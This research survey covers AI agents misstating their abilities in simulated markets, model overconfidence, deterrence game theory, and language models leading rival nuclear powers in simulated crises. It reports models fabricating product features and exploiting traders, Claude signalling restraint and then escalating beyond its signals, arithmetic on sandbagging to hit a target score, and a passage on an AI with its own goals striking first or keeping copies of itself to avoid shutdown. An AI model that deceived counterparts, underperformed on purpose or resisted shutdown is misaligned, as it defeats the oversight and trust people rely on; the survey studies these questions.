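Here *D* is the share of customers who complain, *r* is the merchant's current reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity. The penalty ignores complaints up to *τ* so that honest merchants don't suffer when a few satisfied customers complain by mistake. The term with *λ* makes each further complaint count more against a trusted merchant, whose customers are less likely to notice a lie. With *λ* at 3.6, each further complaint counts 4.6 times as much against a merchant with a perfect reputation as against one with none. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, whereas a strong flat penalty reduced their sales by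 9%.

A lower reputation meant fewer sales, but this alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote. They changed only if they also received a short note after the drop that told them to reconsider what they had done but didn't mention honesty. For the two models that had fabricated most, the share of false features was then 57 and 62 percentage points lower than for merchants that faced no penalty and received a neutral note. For the other two models, it was 17 and 34 points lower. Merchants began lying again once their reputation recovered, unless the lesson stayed in their memory.

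The same models stopped much of their lying when it reduced their sales, which counts against the idea that competition always makes deception stable. The result also exposes a weakness in the theory of bluffing, which assumes that agents respond to a penalty without being reminded of it. But these merchants were older models, and newer ones may need fewer reminders.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a simulated market for second-hand goods. Agents could rate each other, and buyers who met a seller in person could inspect the item first. In each run, the tested model controlled 20 of the 100 agents for a simulated week and was instructed to describe items truthfully. The runs covered five models and three markets and included 916 agreed sales. Sellers tried to overstate an item's condition only 9 times, but they tried to promise one item to several buyers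 71 times.

The researchers then told the same agents to exploit other traders, for example by overstating the condition of their goods. GPT-5.4 tried this 677 times, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 272 times and GPT-OSS-120B 102 times, but GPT-5.5 only 3 times and GPT-5.4-mini twice. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent. Wang and colleagues also recalculated earnings assuming that every inspection exposed a missing or overstated item and that the buyer then refused it. Earnings then rose only from $17.65 to $18.18, so such inspections would remove almost all of the gain from cheating.

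These agents mostly described goods, but some also exaggerated their own reputations, for instance by claiming good reviews that didn't exist. In the three original markets, which ran for 30 days, agents tried this 297 times. Other agents could look up a trader's profile, and the researchers recorded no case of one acting on a false claim.

These results contrast sharply with the Bidding Arena's, but the studies differ in too many ways to say why. Wang and colleagues used newer models, told them to be truthful and gave buyers some means of checking. An experiment that changed one of these conditions at a time, with agents selling their own skills, would be more informative.

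### How well models know their own strength

Even a truthful agent will misstate its abilities if it misjudges them. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying. Every model overestimated its success, though most could still tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally more accurate, but the Claude models did improve.

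Overconfidence is also a problem on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software problems. A separate copy of the same model then reviewed each finished solution and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Solutions that worked | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 38 points |
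| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 34 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 55 points |

A client that hired whichever model sounded most confident would choose Gemini, the least successful of the three, even if none of the models lied.

The estimates were also poor at distinguishing solutions that worked from those that failed. Given a random success and a random failure, reviewers gave the success the higher estimate 58% of the time for GPT, 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini, compared with 50% for guessing. Estimates made before any work began did slightly better, at 62%, 64% and 53%, perhaps because a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. With only 100 problems, these differences could be due to chance.

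Watching the work in progress was no more helpful. GPT and Claude became less confident in most cases as the work went on, but their confidence fell by almost the same amount whether the attempt later succeeded or failed.

Newer tests give similar results. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success at tasks done by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small one, by 38 to 41. On the harder of two task sets, every model's estimates fell, but by less than its success rate. If weaker models generally overrate themselves more, their claims will make them look closer in ability to strong models than they are.

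Each gap depends partly on how hard the tasks were. A model that solves 22% of problems can overestimate its success rate by up to 78 points, but one that solves 95% can overestimate it by at most 5. We therefore can't infer from these figures how overconfident a model would be in work it usually does well.

Barkan and colleagues have evidence that the models' overconfidence was more than a way of writing learned from people, because it also affected their decisions. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, and paid it $1 for each success and charged it $1 for each failure. The model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. Models generally accepted or declined in line with their own estimates, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted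 too many tasks that they then failed.

Experience helped some models. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at the same rate and earned roughly nothing. At the end, every model still estimated its chance of success at above 50%, even though it had failed half the time.

Overconfidence may also interfere with sandbagging. Suppose an agent expects to answer 80% of questions correctly but can answer only 60%, and wants to score exactly 40%. It tries half the questions and fails the rest on purpose, but it gets only 60% of the ones it tries right, so it scores 30%. Barkan and colleagues think current models would miss their targets by enough for evaluators to notice. This matters only to an agent that needs a particular score, because a strong B that just wants to look weak to A can score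 too low and still succeed.

### Judging another agent

Models may also misjudge other models. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini rate their own solutions and each other's. GPT rated its own solutions 23 percentage points higher than Gemini's, while Gemini rated GPT's 19 points higher than its own. GPT had the best success rate in the main experiment, so some of this preference for its solutions was justified. Both models were overconfident about their own solutions and each other's.

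Asking several models doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. When the three models estimated an attempt's chance of success before any work began, they predicted the same outcome in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the researchers instead told them to look for bugs in finished solutions, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

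Descriptions mislead models even more easily than finished work does. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, models acting as buyers chose between an honest listing and one for the same product with invented features. The most sceptical model chose the dishonest listing 80% of the time when it contained one invented feature, and at least 90% when it contained several. Two others chose it at least 95% of the time, however many features were invented. The buyers couldn't check the features, but they should have given added features little weight in a market where most of them are false.

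Judging one solution or listing is easier than judging a rival, because a rival's strength also includes how it would do at tasks nobody has seen it try. Researchers could test this judgment directly by showing a model samples of a rival's work, asking it to estimate its chance of beating that rival in a new contest, and comparing its estimates with the results. They could then vary the rival's strength to see whether the model changed its approach. The Bidding Arena let agents revise their strategies after seeing a rival's statements, but didn't measure whether they responded differently to weak and strong rivals.

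How overconfidence affects a dispute depends on how a model rates its rival. Two equally strong agents that each overrated their own chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points could not settle the 100-point dispute, because their estimates would add up to more than 1.2. Models often overestimate their success at tasks by more than that. But an agent that overrates its rival as much as itself could still judge the odds correctly. The ratings models gave to other models' solutions suggest that these two errors may partly cancel out, though nobody in these studies asked the models who would win.

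### Lies and honest mistakes

The 100-point dispute shows why it matters whether an agent is lying or mistaken. In the bluffing version, a weak B that sincerely thinks it is strong will seize 70 points, just as a strong B does. Suppose again that strong and weak Bs are equally common. If 20% of weak Bs are mistaken, they replace some of the liars, and only another 13% bluff deliberately. The usual third of weak Bs therefore still seize 70 points, A fights as often as before, and 53% of disputes still end in a fight.

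Now suppose half of weak Bs mistakenly believe they are strong, so that a third of all claims to be strong are false. Fighting then earns A 33 points on average and giving in earns 30, so A fights every B that claims to be strong. Weak Bs that know they are weak no longer bluff, because a bluff would always fail. Yet 75% of disputes end in a fight, and two thirds of those fights are against strong Bs.

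Penalties can't prevent these fights, because a weak B that thinks it is strong doesn't expect a penalty. The 50-point penalty that halved fights when every false claim was a lie would make no difference here.

A client can correct for an agent's honest overconfidence if the error is consistent. Kaddour and colleagues found that a statistical correction removed almost all of the average error from GPT's estimates. The corrected estimates were still poor at telling good solutions from bad ones, so a client would mainly learn from them that about a third of GPT's solutions work. The correction would fail against a lying agent, which could raise its claims to offset it.

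To guard against agents that lie about their abilities, Mittal suggests that agents publish the evidence behind their claims, that clients test them on tasks whose answers the clients already know, and that bad results count against them in later dealings.

| | The agent is lying | The agent is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for false claims | Deters it if others keep checking | Has little effect beforehand |
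| Discount based on past exaggeration | Encourages bigger claims | Works if the error is steady |
| Test before a dispute | Exposes the lie | Exposes the error and may correct it |

A test can help whether B is lying or mistaken about its strength. A lying B already knows what the test will show, so the prospect of a test may be enough to deter it from lying. A mistaken B has to take the test and believe the result before it will settle for 30 points. The contract experiment suggests that some models would not learn enough from one failure, so a mistaken B may fail the test and still fight.

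A bet can help A tell the two apart. Suppose B can take the 20-task test described earlier, which a weak agent passes 5% of the time, but loses 10 points if it fails. Passing would raise a weak B's settlement from 30 points to 70. If B knows it is weak, it expects to gain an average of 2 points from passing and lose an average of 9.5 from failing, so it declines the bet. A weak B that thinks it is strong accepts, as the overconfident models accepted their contracts, and usually fails the test.

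## Whether knowing each other's strength makes deterrence stable

So far, B's strength has mostly affected how A and B split a prize. It can also affect whether A attacks at all. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. It is stable if neither side gains by attacking, and if small errors, such as a slightly wrong estimate of the other side's strength, don't change that.

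Tests and inspections can make deterrence more stable by reducing such errors, but they can also make it less stable by removing the uncertainty that was protecting a weak agent.

### When hidden strength protects the weak

Suppose agent A can attack agent B to seize B's servers. A gains 60 points on average if B is weak and loses 90 if B is strong. If A thinks B is strong with probability *s*, its expected gain from attacking is 60(1 − *s*) − 90*s* = 60 − 150*s* points, so A attacks when *s* is below 0.4. In general, an attacker that gains *g* against a weak defender and loses *l* against a strong one attacks when *s* is below *g*/(*g* + *l*).

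If half the defenders are strong and A can't tell which, A would lose 15 points on average by attacking, so it attacks nobody. If strength then becomes visible, A attacks the weak half. When only 30% of defenders are strong, A gains 15 points on average by attacking an unknown defender, so it attacks everyone. Making strength visible then protects the strong 30%, and the weak are no worse off, since A would have attacked them anyway.

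| Strong defenders | Attacked if strength is hidden | Attacked if strength is visible | A's average gain, hidden | A's average gain, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 80% | 30 | 48 |
| 30% | 100% | 70% | 15 | 42 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 30 |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 0 | 12 |

Transparency prevents attacks when fewer than 40% of defenders are strong, and causes them when more than 40% are. The attacker, A, gains from transparency in every row, so an attacker may ask for more of it whether or not it would prevent attacks.

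Hidden strength also deters less reliably than visible strength. Suppose A wrongly thinks it would lose only 50 points to a strong defender, a mistake that overconfident agents, including many language models, could easily make. Its threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.55, so if half of defenders are strong and strength is hidden, it attacks all of them. If A could see which defenders were strong, it would still leave those alone, because it would expect to lose 50 points by attacking one. However, only strong agents benefit from visible strength.

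A test doesn't have to be very accurate to expose weak defenders. If half of defenders are strong, A attacks those that fail the test as long as it is right more than 60% of the time. At 90% accuracy, A attacks 90% of weak defenders and 10% of strong ones.

### How strong defenders expose weak ones

When an attacker can't tell strong defenders from weak ones and so attacks neither, a strong defender has no reason to prove its strength. That changes if attacker A can also make smaller attacks. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An AI adviser, whose only goal is to help the defender, knows which it is and can prove it publicly. The table shows how many points each side gets.

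| What the attacker does | Strong defender gets | Attacker gets if the defender is strong | Weak defender gets | Attacker gets if the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a major attack | 0 | −2 | −10 | 3 |
| Makes a minor attack | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Stays away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Without the adviser, the attacker would average 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from staying away, so it makes a minor attack and the defender gets 2. With the adviser, a strong defender gets 3, because the adviser proves the defender's strength and the attacker stays away. But the attacker now takes silence as a sign of weakness and makes a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average falls from 2 to −3.5.

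The same unravelling lowered a silent B's share of the prize, but here weak defenders lose far more than strong ones gain. The adviser could restore the average of 2 by committing to silence before it learns the defender's strength. If it waited, it would always want to reveal a strong defender. The defender could be a person, a company or another program, and an AI agent able to prove its own strength would face the same problem.

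Mattsson and colleagues prove that such games exist but don't show that they are common. If only 20% of defenders were strong, an attacker without information would make major attacks on everyone, and defenders would average −8. The adviser would then raise the average slightly, to −7.4, by protecting the strong defenders.

In another of their examples, even private advice harms the defender. The defender can guess which of two equally likely situations it is in, or decline to guess. A wrong guess is disastrous, so without advice it declines, and the attacker's best reply leaves the defender with 3 points. A private adviser lets the defender guess correctly, but the attacker knows the adviser exists and changes its move, which leaves the defender with 2. An agent can therefore end up worse off by becoming more capable if its rival knows and adapts.

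### A test that reveals less

Partial disclosure can avoid some of this harm. In another game, Mattsson and colleagues show that an adviser can raise the defender's average payoff from 0.5 to 0.75 by revealing some situations and staying quiet about others, while revealing everything leaves it at 0.5.

Something similar is possible in the attack example. Suppose 30 of every 100 defenders are strong, and an inspector sets a test easy enough that all 30 pass, along with 30 of the 70 weak ones. Half of the defenders that pass are strong, so A leaves all 60 alone and attacks only the 40 that fail. A would attack the 70 weak defenders if it knew each defender's strength, and all 100 if it didn't know any defender's strength.

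If the test were easier still and 45 weak defenders passed, only 25 would fail. But a defender that passed would then have exactly a 40% chance of being strong, and the slightest error could lead A to attack all 75 that passed. The inspector therefore has to accept less reliable protection in order to protect more defenders.

An easy test works only if A has no better source of information and strong defenders don't ask for a harder test. If A made minor attacks on agents that had passed, strong defenders would want to distinguish themselves, and weak defenders would lose their protection.

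### When one side expects to fall behind

Two agents that know each other's strength exactly may still fight if that strength is about to change. Suppose that in the 100-point dispute, A has a 70% chance of winning a fight today, and both agents know that an upgrade B will finish next week will cut that chance to 30%. The prize yields its value over several years, so a deal that lasts only a week is worth almost nothing.

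A fight today is worth 60 points to A and 20 to B. Both would do better if B let A have 65 points permanently. After the upgrade, however, B could get 60 points by fighting and would refuse to settle for less. A could then keep at most 40, whatever B had promised, so A attacks today. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and it leads to an attack whenever A's chance of winning will fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting, which are 20 percentage points here. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2006 paper by Robert Powell as the standard account of how this can happen between fully informed states.

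B would gain by hiding the upgrade until it was finished. But if A suspects a hidden upgrade, it may attack even if B isn't planning one. Suppose that if A waits, the two will split the prize according to their odds of winning a fight, which gives A 70 points if B doesn't upgrade and 30 if it does. Fighting today is worth 60 points to A, so A attacks if it thinks an upgrade is more than 25% likely. B could prevent the attack by proving that it had no upgrade coming, but A would attack if it saw proof of one.

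Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider whether the United States or China might start a preventive war over AI. States have fought such wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. But superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks also might not stop a rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be more likely to risk war if a rival's AI systems were evidently improving themselves at great speed, so visible progress could trigger an attack that uncertainty had prevented.

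### When it pays to strike first

Deterrence also depends on how much of the defender's strength survives a surprise attack. In the attack example, suppose a surprise attack disables a strong defender with probability *d*. A then gains 60 points, as it would against a weak defender, and otherwise loses 90. Attacking a defender known to be strong is worthwhile if 60*d* is greater than 90(1 − *d*), so *d* must be above 0.6. If half of defenders are strong and strength is hidden, A attacks everyone once *d* is above 0.2.

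Surprise can also cause a fight between equals. Suppose A and B are equally strong, but whichever attacks first wins 65% of the time. In the 100-point dispute, each side then expects 55 points from attacking first, and no split can give both that much, just as when both were too optimistic.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI often favours attackers. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that defenders missed, and power grids and water systems may run unpatched software for years, partly because operators can't interrupt them to install updates. Frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient. By the same reasoning, an AI agent could discourage a first strike by fixing its flaws quickly and keeping copies of itself elsewhere, as long as the copies had enough compute to retaliate.

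Most of this debate is about states, but Rendall and colleagues describe the same danger between humans and an AI system with its own goals. Before the system became superintelligent, humans might fear losing control of it, and it might expect them to shut it down. Each side could then have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

### Promises from a side that is about to win

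A side about to become dominant could try to prevent an attack by promising not to abuse its power. Patell and Guest model this for a state, such as the United States, about to gain a "decisive strategic advantage" from AI, meaning a lasting ability to get its way against any rival.

In their model, state A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, and state B then decides whether to start a preventive war, which takes *c* points from each side. If B holds back, A gains the advantage and chooses whether to use it against B. Using it is worth *V*<sub>D</sub> to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one, and takes *V*<sub>B</sub> from B, which is more than a war would take. For example, let *c* be 20 points and *V*<sub>D</sub> and *V*<sub>B</sub> both be 100.

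A can't prove its restraint by throwing away points. A restrained A would throw away up to 20 points to avoid a war, but an aggressive A would throw away up to 120, because avoiding the war would also let it gain 100 points later. An aggressive A would therefore match any sacrifice a restrained A was willing to make.

A penalty for breaking the promise works if it is at least *V*<sub>D</sub>, which is 100 points here. Even an aggressive A then keeps its promise, so B can hold back without knowing which kind of A it faces. A deposit that A gets back only if it keeps its promise has the same effect.

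A decisive advantage weakens the penalties meant to restrain the state that holds it. A dominant state has less to fear from other countries' disapproval, and a sum of money that looks huge today may be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it broke its promise. But an aggressive United States might take them back by force.

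A's intentions may also change before it gains the advantage. If a restrained A has a probability *p* of turning aggressive, B expects to lose *pV*<sub>B</sub> by waiting and *c* by fighting, so B waits only if *p* is at most *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>, or 20% here. Patell and Guest apply this argument even to promises backed by a large enough penalty, but in their model such a penalty would also restrain an A that had turned aggressive, so a change of intentions is dangerous when the penalty is too small.

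The same 20% threshold shows why they are more hopeful when B is uncertain. Suppose B sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that A would then get it, and a 50% chance that A would then use it against B. B's estimate of the overall risk is 12.5%, which is below the threshold, so B holds back without any signal from A.

A more ambitious approach would make abuse impossible, for instance by training every American AI system to refuse to help with it. Rivals would have to verify that known systems would refuse and that no secret ones existed. The systems would also have to build the same restriction into any successors they helped develop. An AI agent about to get a major upgrade would face a similar problem, since its rivals would want to know whether the upgraded agent would keep its predecessor's promises.

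### How quickly an estimate of strength ages

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard AI test falls 13-fold a year. The decline is fastest when AI first reaches that score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

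If the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, the same budget buys twice as much of it after a little over three months. Suppose A tests B and finds that they are equally strong. B then keeps switching to cheaper models, while A changes nothing and assumes that B hasn't changed either. In the table, B's strength is assumed to grow in proportion to how much it can run, and the contest is assumed to depend heavily on luck (*d* = 1 in the contest formula).

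| Age of A's estimate | B's strength compared with A's | B's true chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| New | Equal | 50% |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 55% |
| 3 months | 1.9 times | 66% |
| 6 months | 3.6 times | 78% |
| 12 months | 13 times | 93% |

After about four months, B knows it has a 70% chance of winning, while A still puts its own chance at 50%. These add up to 120%, the highest total at which the two can still settle the 100-point dispute. If A's estimate were any older, no split would satisfy both.

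Strength may change more slowly than this. Prices fall for everyone, so the odds stay the same if both sides upgrade at the same pace. Running twice as many copies may not make an agent twice as strong. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report behind the estimate, uses five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which measures attack or defence.

In the attack example, a weak agent can become safer as its rival's estimate of its strength gets older. Suppose A finds that B is weak, but a weak agent has a 10% chance each month of getting an upgrade that makes it strong. After five months there is a 41% chance that B is strong, which is enough to deter A. A therefore has a reason to attack soon after finding that B is weak, so weak agents are most at risk just after an inspection.

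### Deterring the race itself

The best-known proposal for deterrence with AI is about states, and it aims to stop them from developing a dominant AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that tries to build such an AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly and, if that fails, by openly attacking its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this is already the default, because large AI projects are hard to protect from hackers, disloyal employees and missiles.

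Sabotage has to be very likely to deter a state from pursuing such a large prize. Suppose dominance is worth 100 points and a failed project wastes 40. A state will pursue it unless it thinks its rivals have at least a 71% chance of stopping it. Rivals can't stop a project they don't know about, so the proposal depends on spying and inspection. AI inspectors might examine code on site and report only whether it broke the rules. The proposal also recommends agreements not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

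Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object that better surveillance and security could make sabotage infeasible. The threat would then depend on missiles alone, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, makes the more basic objection that a state can't make a clear threat against a technology nobody can yet describe, or easily tell when a rival is close to building it. Lonergan thinks states have a better chance of deterring specific uses of military AI, though threats to power or chip supplies might influence its development.

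### Whether AI agents could do better than states

DiGiovanni and Clifton make the strongest case for optimism about AI agents themselves. Their agents disclose their strength in return for binding promises about how others will use the information. In the attack example, suppose A would gain 60 points by attacking a weak B, and B would lose 100. If A could bind itself not to attack, B could reveal its weakness and hand over 80 points, and both would be better off than after an attack. Transparency would still leave B worse off than secrecy if A would otherwise have left it alone. Binding promises could also solve the upgrade problem, as long as the upgraded B had to honour them.

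Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI could help states monitor arms control agreements, make binding commitments and avoid some human errors of judgement. Lonergan writes that AI could improve deterrence by giving each side better information about the other, if the systems are reliable.

The first reason for pessimism is that AI is hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that states can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, and current assessments are often wrong. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. Patell and Guest warn that dangerous abilities may emerge as a by-product of general progress, which could surprise even developers. Lonergan notes that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and that companies keep much about their models secret.

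Opacity can sometimes make deterrence more stable. Lonergan describes Edward Geist's argument that AI may be better at deceiving enemies than at finding their weapons. This would preserve nuclear deterrence, because no attacker could be confident of destroying all of an enemy's weapons. As in the attack example, this protection lasts only while the attacker thinks a strong response is likely enough.

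Automatic retaliation makes a threat more credible, because no human can hesitate to carry it out. But Lonergan explains that deterrence also requires reassurance, since a rival has no reason to hold back if it expects punishment anyway. A system that acts too fast for anyone to stop it may punish a rival that has already backed down. Lonergan is writing about state-controlled military AI, but agents acting on their own would face the same danger. Kenneth Payne's simulated crises offer some evidence of how language models behave under such pressure.

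## Language models deterring each other in simulated crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had language models lead rival nuclear powers through simulated crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in total, and the models wrote about 780,000 words explaining their choices.

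### How a game works

One state, Alpha, has better technology and more nuclear weapons, while the other, Beta, has a much larger army. On each turn, both models go through three steps without seeing each other's choices. Each model first assesses the situation, including whether its rival keeps its word, and then forecasts the rival's next action. Finally, it publicly signals what it intends to do and privately chooses an action, which may differ from the signal.

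Each model receives its rival's signal only on the next turn, along with the rival's action. The signal therefore can't mislead the model about that action, but it does affect the sender's reputation. Each model has a record of its rival's signals and actions over the last five turns, and major nuclear escalations that went beyond the signal stay on record longer.

The models choose actions from a ladder of 30 options. They see a description of each option but not its points.

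| Points | Number of options | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | 8 | Concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender |
| 0 | 1 | Return to positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | 11 | Protests, sanctions and conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | 4 | Nuclear warnings, a test explosion and threats |
| 450 to 725 | 3 | Limited nuclear strikes |
| 850 and 950 | 2 | Threats of all-out nuclear attack |
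| 1,000 | 1 | All-out nuclear war |

The side that takes the more aggressive action gains territory, and it gains more when the gap between the two actions is larger. A big enough lead in territory wins the game at once. Otherwise, the side ahead at the end wins.

Accidents can also make an action more aggressive than the model intended. Any action at 125 points or above can accidentally move one to three steps up the ladder. The chance of this is 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how likely the model thinks a miscalculation is. Only the side that had the accident knows about it. At 10%, a side that takes ten such actions has a 65% chance of at least one accident. Accidents happened on 46 turns and in 18 of the 21 games.

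### How honest the signals were

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Actions that went further than the signal | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Average forecast error, in ladder points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

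Claude was more honest when the stakes were low. Below 200 points, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500 points, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced, and above 500 points 60% did. Payne thinks Claude deliberately built trust and then exploited it. In one private note he quotes in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Claude described a sudden escalation as taking advantage of a rival that expected restraint.

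Payne's measure of honesty probably exaggerates this pattern. It counts an action as matching its signal if the two are within 50 points, but the steps on the ladder are much smaller at the bottom than at the top. Announcing a border raid (50) and then bombing targets deep inside the rival's territory (90) therefore counts as a match, while announcing a limited nuclear strike (450) and taking the next step up (575) does not. Grouping turns by the action taken also makes high actions look more deceptive, because few signals could have been higher.

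Accidents appear to count as broken promises too. On the last turn of one game against Gemini, GPT signalled 725 points and chose 725, but an accident raised its action to 1,000, which meant all-out war. Payne presents this as GPT exploiting its reputation for restraint. GPT's signal was honest, although its choice was far more violent than its earlier behaviour.

No model told its rival that an escalation had been an accident, although the instructions prompted the models to consider doing so. Rivals generally treated accidents as deliberate. An explanation might not have helped, since a model that had escalated on purpose could have said the same thing. Claude noted that an accident its rival didn't know about could provide cover for a deliberate escalation.

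### When a cautious rival attacks

A few forecasting mistakes were very damaging, which the average errors don't show. GPT was cautious in games without a deadline, and its rivals learned that they could escalate safely. When a deadline approached and GPT faced defeat, it escalated sharply.

In a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. It took GPT's earlier failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude forecast that GPT would conduct a nuclear test, but GPT threatened an all-out attack and won. In the game that ended with GPT's accident, Gemini had forecast a purely conventional offensive. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat.

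These forecasters treated past restraint as evidence of what GPT would do at the deadline. Suppose half of cautious models never use nuclear weapons, and the other half use them only when they are about to lose at a deadline. Both kinds behave alike for the first 18 turns (a pooling outcome), so the chance of a strike at the deadline is still 50%. A forecaster that assumed every turn carried the same independent chance of a strike would estimate that chance at about 5% after 18 peaceful turns.

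GPT made the opposite mistake about Claude, attributing Claude's habit of going further than it signaled to poor self-control rather than a deliberate strategy. GPT's forecasts of rivals' actions were 43 points too low on average, while Gemini's were 55 points too high and Claude's were nearly unbiased.

### Whether threats worked

The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Rivals de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of these threats. They de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions, which include warnings and threats as well as strikes. For actions at 450 points or above, Payne gives a de-escalation rate of 18% in the main text, but the detailed count is 4 out of 28, or 14%.

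Payne concludes that threats more often provoke escalation than compliance, but the figures don't establish this. Rivals de-escalated after 27% of threats, but the other 73% include cases where the rival carried on as before. If the threat was meant to stop the rival from going further, it may have worked in those cases. The figures also need a comparison with turns on which nobody made a threat. If rivals de-escalated on 15% of those turns, threats helped, but if they did so on 40%, threats backfired.

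The evidence that credible threats speed up conflict is weaker still, because it comes from the three games in which models played themselves. The two Claudes considered each other highly credible, reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. The two GPTs also considered each other highly credible, but their game ran for all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. The two Geminis trusted each other least and reached the nuclear level on turn 1. A model's credibility seems to matter less than what its rivals believe it will do, since GPT's rivals often believed that it would hold back.

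No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game. The mildest option they used, returning to the positions before the crisis, made up 6.9% of choices. The game's rules help to explain this. A model that makes a concession while its rival advances loses territory on that turn, and the two sides can't agree on a split that both prefer to fighting. In one scenario, the instructions also warn that backing down would lead allies to defect.

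### What each side knew about the other's strength

The experiment is mainly about intentions and resolve, because each model sees figures for its own forces and its rival's on every turn. In the sample display, a model has 39% of the two sides' total conventional power and 57% of their nuclear power. A model therefore has little opportunity to bluff about its forces or hide them, and no reason to test its rival's.

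The models also received descriptions of the leaders, which makes it harder to tell how well the models judged each other. In Alpha's briefing, Beta's leader is erratic and has a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. Payne describes Gemini as a "madman" that deliberately cultivated unpredictability, but when Gemini wrote about its "intuitive with bravado" style, it was repeating the description of Beta's leader in its instructions. Each model played both sides over the tournament, so the roles can't explain all the differences between models.

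Each model's skill at the game was one capability that did remain private. Models rated their rivals' ability to forecast and to judge credibility, and GPT similarly judged that Claude had poor self-control. That judgment was wrong if Claude escalated on purpose, as Payne believes. These ratings bear more directly on how AI agents judge each other's strength than the results on signals do.

King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) emphasises that willingness to escalate often mattered more than raw capability. This is largely because, under the simulation's rules, territory depends mainly on which side acts more aggressively. Stronger forces reduce a side's losses in combat, but a strong side that holds back still loses territory.

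### Deadlines, accidents and small numbers

GPT played only 12 games against other models. It won six of the eight with a deadline and none of the four without one. If the six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, there would be a 3% chance of all of them falling in games with a deadline, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the deadlines may not explain the difference, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, including one in which the rival was about to launch a nuclear attack and another in which defeat would destroy the government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines and the scenarios.

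The contest over mineral deposits gives better evidence of the deadline's effect. GPT used nuclear weapons there too, although the contest threatened economic decline rather than the state's survival. GPT's reasoning on the final turn of one such game was that it was behind and would have no later chance to recover. But the instructions said that whoever held more territory at the deadline would win everything, so the deadline changed the stakes as well as the time available.

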